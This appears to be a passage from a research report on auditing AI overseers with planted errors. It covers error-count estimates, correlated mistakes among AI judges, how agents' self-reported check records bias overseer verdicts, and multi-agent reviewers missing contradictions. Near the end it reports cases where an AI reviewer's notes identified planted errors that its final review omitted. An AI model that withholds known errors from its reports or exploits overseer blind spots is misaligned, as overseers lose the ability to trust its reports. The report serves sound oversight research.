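The weakness of this method is the assumption that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose a text has 50 conspicuous and 50 subtle errors. Reviewer A finds 80 per cent of the conspicuous ones, reviewer B finds 60 per cent, and each finds 10 per cent of the subtle ones. If they work independently, these are the numbers to expect:

| | Conspicuous | Subtle | All errors together |
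|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the text | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by A | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Found by B | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Found by both | 24 | 0.5 | 24.5 |
| Estimate, *ab*/*c* | 50 | 50 | 64 |

When all the errors are pooled, the formula gives a total of 64 instead of 100. The two reviewers have found 55.5 different errors between them, so the estimate suggests that about nine remain, when the real number is 44.5. The estimate is too low because most of the errors B finds are conspicuous, so A finds 70 per cent of the errors on B's list but only 45 per cent of all errors. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, written for volunteers who proofread digitised books, also warns that the formula underestimates the remaining errors when some are harder to find than others.

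Estimating the two groups separately gives the right totals on paper, but an actual count can't be 0.5. There is a 60 per cent chance that the reviewers have no subtle errors in common, and the formula then divides by zero. A version by Chapman, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) sets out, avoids this:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(a+1)(b+1)}{c+1} - 1$$

If each reviewer finds five subtle errors, this gives 35 when the two lists share no errors and 17 when they share one, both well below 50. The text would need 1,000 subtle errors for us to expect even ten to appear on both lists.

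False alarms instead raise the estimate, because an imaginary error is likely to be on only one list. If A also reports 15 errors that don't exist, the combined estimate rises from 64 to 86, which is closer to the truth only because one mistake partly cancels the other. Someone therefore has to check that the reported errors are real before anyone uses the formula.

Planted errors avoid the need for overlap because they measure each reviewer's detection rate directly. If A catches 10 of 100 planted subtle errors and finds six natural ones of similar difficulty, the work probably contained about 60 such natural errors. This estimate is rough, because the 95 per cent interval for A's detection rate runs from about 5.5 to 17 per cent, which implies 34 to 109 natural errors even before allowing for chance in the count of six. Litvak (2026) proposes scaling up counts in a similar way in *How Well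 Does AI Peer Review Work?* and points out that this fails for types of error that no reviewer catches.

### Reviewers that miss the same errors

The two-reviewer estimate also assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent, and several studies from 2026 found that the errors of AI models often aren't. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

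$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that arises because the models tend to make the same mistakes. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", both models in a pair accepted 13.3 per cent of the false claims on average. Chance accounted for 9.3 percentage points of this and correlation for 4.0.

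Choosing models from different developers, a common precaution, made little difference when Gorbett and colleagues tested it with simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent.

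Even a modest correlation between the reviewers can make the two-reviewer estimate much too low. In the worked example, a correlation of one third would raise the share of subtle errors that both reviewers miss only from 81 to 84 per cent. But it would also raise the number that both find from 0.5 to 2, which would cut the estimate for subtle errors from 50 to 12.5.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

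$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of 21 judges, which was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

Even judges with different designs can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, with three language models that reason before they answer. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0 per cent of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if the errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers, though, because human raters had disagreed about most of the items.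 The same may apply to Kohli's study, which took the majority view of 100 people as correct.

Reviewers who search long papers for errors complement one another more. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the best model found 71.6 per cent of the errors and six models together found 83.3 per cent. But if all errors had been equally hard to find and the six models had missed them independently, together they would have missed under 1 per cent instead of 16.7 per cent. Neither study measured false alarms, which also add up when reviewers pool their reports.

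Giving reviewers different ways of checking may help more than giving them different models. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, has separate modules that must read the cited papers and check numbers with code, while Claude Code chooses what to check. Whether one system found a particular citation or numerical error was almost unrelated to whether the other did, with correlations of about 0.04. Auditors can test their own overseers in the same way, by counting the planted errors at each level that two overseers both miss.

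### What the overseer gets to see

AI agents often hand over their work with a record of how they did it, and this record can affect the overseer's verdict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, five models acted as overseers and checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Each recommendation either met every requirement or violated exactly one, and the reviews supplied as evidence always revealed the violation. In some conditions, the models also saw a record of the checks the recommending system claimed to have made.

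The overseers rejected at least 99 per cent of the wrong recommendations however detailed the record was, but they also rejected many correct ones. Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 58 per cent of the correct recommendations when it saw no record, and 96 per cent when it saw the most elaborate one. These figures come from the condition in which the customer reviews didn't say which restaurant they were about. Across all five overseers in that condition, false alarms rose from 39 to 60 per cent, while *d′* stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The records had mainly lowered the amount of evidence the overseers needed to reject a recommendation.

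With the most elaborate record, labelling each review with the restaurant's name reduced Qwen's false alarm rate from 96 to 65 per cent. The records affected two Claude Opus models much less. Their false alarm rates rose from 22 to 30 per cent and from 26 to 37 per cent without the labels, and hardly rose with them.

An audit that included only wrong recommendations would have rated Qwen as nearly perfect, because it would have missed the correct recommendations that Qwen rejected. Qwen's stated confidence wouldn't have revealed these mistakes either. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when Qwen wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when Qwen rightly accepted one. The planted errors were all visible in the evidence, so the study can't show whether a persuasive record helps hide subtle errors.

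Dividing a long document among several agents creates a different problem, because some errors become visible only when someone compares two distant sections. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted 16 contradictions of this kind in four long documents. In one contract, a clause sent all disputes to arbitration, while another sent disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo. When one agent read the whole document, nine of the ten models tested missed between 21 and 38 per cent of the contradictions. When five agents each reviewed different sections and the system combined their findings into one report, the same nine missed between 74 and 100 per cent. (The tenth missed almost everything in both conditions.)

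The sections named in the agents' instructions didn't match those in the documents. Fukui corrected this flaw and reran the test with one model and two documents. Detection still fell from 87.5 per cent with one agent to 15.0 per cent with five. Asking the agents to be stricter probably wouldn't have helped much, because *d′* was never above 0.7 in the main test when the work was divided. An audit of such a system should therefore include errors that cross the boundaries between agents, as well as errors that a single agent can see.

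In one of Fukui's runs, the agents' private notes described how several sections of the contract, read together, all favoured the same party, but the final report mentioned none of the four contradictions. Fukui interprets this as a fault that the model saw and didn't report. But the notes describe a one-sided contract, not conflicting clauses, so the model may not have recognised the contradictions. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports clearer cases, in which an AI reviewer identified planted errors in its log but left them out of its final review. If auditors can see an overseer's notes, they should score them separately from the report, because an error that appears only in the notes calls for better reporting, while one that appears in neither calls for better detection.

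### Errors the auditors can't plant

Auditors can plant only errors that they can devise and verify. If an AI system works at a level they can't follow, its mistakes may be unlike the errors they plant, so a high detection rate for planted errors doesn't show that the overseer would catch the system's own mistakes. Having a model write the errors doesn't necessarily help. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such errors may be the kind that models tend to notice, so the test could overstate how well model reviewers do.

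Auditors can partly address this problem by first testing human reviewers. Experts plant errors that less knowledgeable reviewers couldn't have devised, and the auditors measure how quickly detection falls as the knowledge gap widens. If reviewers one step below the experts catch 60 per cent of the errors and those two steps below catch 20 per cent, the auditors have reason to distrust an overseer who is even further behind. However, they can't calculate that overseer's miss rate from the trend, because it may not continue in the same way.

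Auditors can also use questions whose answers they know by other means. A laboratory might withhold the result of an expensive experiment, ask the AI system to predict it and see whether the overseer objects to an analysis that leads to the wrong prediction. If the overseer approves the analysis, the auditors know the overseer missed something, even if they don't understand the analysis well enough to say what. This method works only for questions that someone can eventually settle, so it may never test an AI system's judgement about which research direction is promising.

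Pairs of opposite claims can reveal some errors even when nobody knows the answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. These contradictions revealed between 30 and 78 per cent of the errors that pairs of models shared, depending on the dataset, both before and after correcting for the tendency to answer "yes". The check missed the rest, mostly because at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The method can therefore prove that an overseer makes errors but can't rule them out.

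An overseer may be able to check parts of a piece of work even when it can't check all of it. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Code found 91 per cent of the numerical errors when it could run code, while the same model with the same instructions but no tools found 79 per cent. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, found 47 per cent of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 27 per cent. Claude Code could have downloaded those papers but never did, so a system may skip a check that is optional. In the machine learning papers, reading the cited papers gave no clear advantage, perhaps because the models already knew that literature well. Skepthical still missed about half of the citation errors, mainly because it hadn't selected the affected claims for checking.

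Checking the parts also can't reveal a missing part. The seven errors that no system found in Litvak's test were all omissions. For one, Litvak removed a paper's statements about preregistration and about reporting all its measures, which readers need to judge whether the researchers picked out favourable results. He knew about these gaps because he had made them. For gaps that no auditor would think to create, an audit report should give the miss rate as unknown and not substitute the rate for the hardest planted errors.
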